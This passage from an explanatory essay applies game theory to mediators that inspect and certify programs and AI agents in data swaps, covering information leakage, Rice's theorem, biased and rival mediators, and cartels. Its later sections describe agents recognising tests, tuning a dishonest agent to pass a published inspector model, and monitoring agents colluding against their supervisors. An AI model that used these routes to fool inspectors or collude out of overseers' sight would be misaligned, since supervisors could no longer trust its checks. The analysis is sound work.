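4. It deletes its copies of the programs.

A company whose own program passes learns exactly whether the other's does. A company whose program fails learns nothing, since the verdict is "not both" in any case. Outsiders learn less. If they thought that each program would pass with probability 0.6, independently of the other, then after "not both" they should believe that company 1's program passes with probability

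$$\frac{0.6 \cdot 0.4}{1 - 0.6^2} = 0.375$$

and the same for company 2's.

A mediator's verdict can reveal much less than an inspection by the other side. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's two-country example, a mediator could report only whether country 2's army was strong, without revealing the army's weak point.

A company may learn a great deal by varying its own program between tests, though repeating a test on the same programs reveals nothing new. Suppose company 2 has a secret minimum price for its data, a whole number from 0 to 1,023. Its program passes if company 1's program offers at least that much. Company 1 first submits a program that offers 511. If the verdict is "both pass", the minimum is at most 511, and company 1 next offers 255. If the verdict is "not both", it next offers 767. Each verdict halves the range, so ten verdicts reveal the exact minimum.

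The number of verdicts limits how much can leak. A series of $k$ verdicts has at most $2^k$ possible outcomes, and company 1 can make one best guess for each. If the secret is equally likely to be any of $N$ values, company 1 therefore guesses it correctly with probability at most $2^k/N$. With 1,024 possible values, this limit is 2 in 1,024 after one verdict, and after ten company 1 may know the secret with certainty.

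The mediator should therefore limit the number of verdicts it gives on each program, counting all of a company's accounts together. It also shouldn't add a third message such as "could not decide", which would reveal more about the code. The time the mediator takes to answer can leak information too, so it should announce every verdict after the same delay.

An accurate verdict of "both pass" doesn't force either company to run the program it submitted. Company 1 can delete its program and run another that keeps its data. If company 2 runs its inspected program, company 1 then gets 3 instead of 2. Company 2 has the same option, so the companies are back in the prisoner's dilemma and both defect.

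The mediator can solve this by running the inspected programs itself, with both data sets already inside the enclave. It can also sign a fingerprint of each inspected program, so that each company's system can release data only to an enclave whose attestation matches the signed fingerprint. In both cases, the mediator must also hold constant everything else that affects the program's behaviour. For a language-model agent, this includes the weights, the prompt, the tools and any later instructions from its owner.

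Once both data sets are inside the enclave, the mediator can carry out a simple swap without inspecting the agents. It can check the data and release both sets together, or neither. Inspecting code is more useful when the important action happens later and elsewhere, for instance if each company has promised that its agent will delete the other's data after a month. The mediator must then keep control of each agent for the whole month, because approving an agent on the first day doesn't bind that agent afterwards.

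### What an inspector cannot decide

Rice's theorem implies that no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether that program has a given behavioural property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

To see why, suppose an inspector could always tell whether a program hands over its data. Take any program $P$, and write a new program $Q$ that first runs $P$ and then hands over the data. $Q$ hands over the data only if $P$ eventually stops. By inspecting $Q$, the inspector could therefore tell whether $P$ stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for every $P$.

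A mediator that never certifies a bad program must therefore refuse to certify some good ones. It can search for a proof of good behaviour up to a fixed length, as some of the programs described earlier do, and fail any program for which it finds none. Suppose it certifies 90% of cooperative programs. Two cooperative programs then both pass with probability 0.81, and if they defect whenever either fails, each company expects 1.81 from the data swap instead of 2. Companies would have good reason to write programs that are easy to check.

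The theorem doesn't apply if the mediator accepts only programs from a suitably restricted class. Landis and Schwartzbach note that a contract can demand one exact text, which can be checked without analysing what the program does. The mediator can also require a language without loops, or stop every program after a fixed number of steps. A computer could then answer the question by trying every input, but this may take far too long. A program that reads only 100 bits has about $10^{30}$ possible inputs.

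The same is true of neural networks. A network that reads an input of limited length and gives one answer always stops, so its behaviour is decidable in principle. In practice there are too many prompts to test, and nobody can yet predict from a large model's weights what it will do in every situation. If the agent can also run code and keep notes indefinitely, it is again a general program, and Rice's theorem applies.

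Testing a sample of situations may not settle the matter either, since the agent may recognise the tests. Bad behaviour during the real exchange may also be getting harder to catch. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that its pre-release tests of models indicate that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

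A language model used as the inspector is also vulnerable to attacks prepared in advance. Shumailov and colleagues explain that fully attesting a model in an enclave practically requires making its weights public, which lets attackers develop misleading inputs. A company could try thousands of versions of a dishonest agent on its own copy of the inspector and submit one that passes.

The players can tolerate some errors. If a certified partner keeps its data with probability $e$, a company that cooperates expects $2 - 2e$ from the data swap, which is more than the 1 from mutual defection if $e$ is below 1/2. If a one-sided loss were 20 instead of 1, the company would gain 1 with probability $1-e$ and lose 20 with probability $e$, so $e$ would have to be below 1/21, or about 5%.

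### Biased mediators

An operator may prefer one of the players, perhaps because that player is a better customer. In Chicken, suppose the mediator announces the device that gives each driver an expected payoff of 5.25 but always tells player 1 to dare and player 2 to yield. Both drivers do best by obeying, so player 1 gets 7 and player 2 gets 2. The obedience conditions don't protect player 2, because this outcome is also an equilibrium.

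Player 2 would eventually notice. Under the announced device, a driver hears "yield" three-quarters of the time, so the chance of hearing it ten times in a row is about 6%. A smaller bias is harder to detect. If the mediator lets player 1 dare alone with probability 0.30 and player 2 with probability 0.20, instead of 0.25 each, it moves a quarter of a point per round from player 2 to player 1. Player 2 would need about 300 rounds before the shortfall in "dare" recommendations reached two standard errors.

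An enclave that runs published code prevents the operator from doing this, provided the operator can't influence the random numbers. To ensure that, each player can contribute a secret random number for the mediator to combine with the others. Published code isn't enough if the mediator is a language model, because the bias may be in the weights. A model from a company that also sells one of the agents could favour that agent even if nobody intended it. The players could test for this by giving the mediator the same dispute twice with the names swapped.

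### Rival mediators

Competition among mediators should discourage bias and high fees. In the data swap, delegation raises each company's payoff from 1 to 2, so a mediator with no competitors could charge each company almost 1. If a rival mediator offers the same rule for less, both companies gain by switching to that mediator.

The two companies have to switch mediators together. If they delegate to different mediators, each mediator has only one client and defects on its behalf, so both companies get a payoff of 1. An established mediator can therefore keep its clients even if it is expensive, because each company stays with the mediator it expects the other to use. The mediators could avoid this by recognising each other's rules and treating each other's clients as their own. This is an easier version of the problem of programs that read each other, because mediators publish their rules,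 while companies want to keep their agents' code secret.

Competition can also make mediators worse for everyone. Navigation apps are perhaps the most familiar software that recommends actions in a game, since each driver's travel time depends on the routes others take. Suppose 100 drivers choose between a ring road that always takes 60 minutes and a direct road that takes 0.6 minutes multiplied by the number of cars on it. If everyone takes the direct road, the trip takes 60 minutes. A service that sends half the drivers each way, and rotates who gets which road, cuts the average to 45 minutes.

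A driver sent to the ring road could instead drive directly in 30.6 minutes. A rival app that shows every user their fastest route would therefore attract these drivers, and as they switched, the direct road would fill up again until the trip took 60 minutes. Real navigation services are still useful because they report accidents and closures, and drivers follow them without any guarantee that the routing rule is neutral. But their popularity isn't evidence that drivers would accept a slower route for the common good. Dividing the traffic would be easier for a service that controlled self-driving cars whose owners had delegated the choice of route for a whole year.

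### Collusion against outsiders

The theorems include only the players' payoffs. If two sellers face a prisoner's dilemma over prices, "cooperation" means both charge more, and a mediator that makes this stable organises a cartel at the buyers' expense.

Smart contracts could do the same. *Optimal MEV Extraction Using Absolute Commitments* (2024) describes a game in which several vendors compete for a buyer. One vendor deploys a contract, and in equilibrium the other vendors comply with it and the buyer gains nothing from the purchase. Landis and Schwartzbach recount a similar result about users who pay a miner to include their transactions in the next block of a blockchain. The first user to deploy a contract can get their own transaction included for free and force the others into a lottery for the remaining space. All the users gain, and the miner loses the fees.

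The outsiders may also be the people who supervise AI systems. Some safety methods have AI agents check each other's work and report problems. Duclaux and colleagues point out that if each agent is tempted to report the other but both prefer that neither does, they are in a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation is collusion. In their experiments, giving simple programs more information about each other increased both the cooperation that equilibria could sustain and the cooperation that emerged when successful programs spread through a population.

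A mediator that certifies "both pass" provides this kind of information. A supervisor whose agents are supposed to check each other may therefore want to stop them from using a mediator, or allow only one whose code and verdicts the supervisor can inspect. A mediator is often useful because it keeps each player's information secret from the other, but keeping that information secret from everyone else also makes collusion harder to detect.
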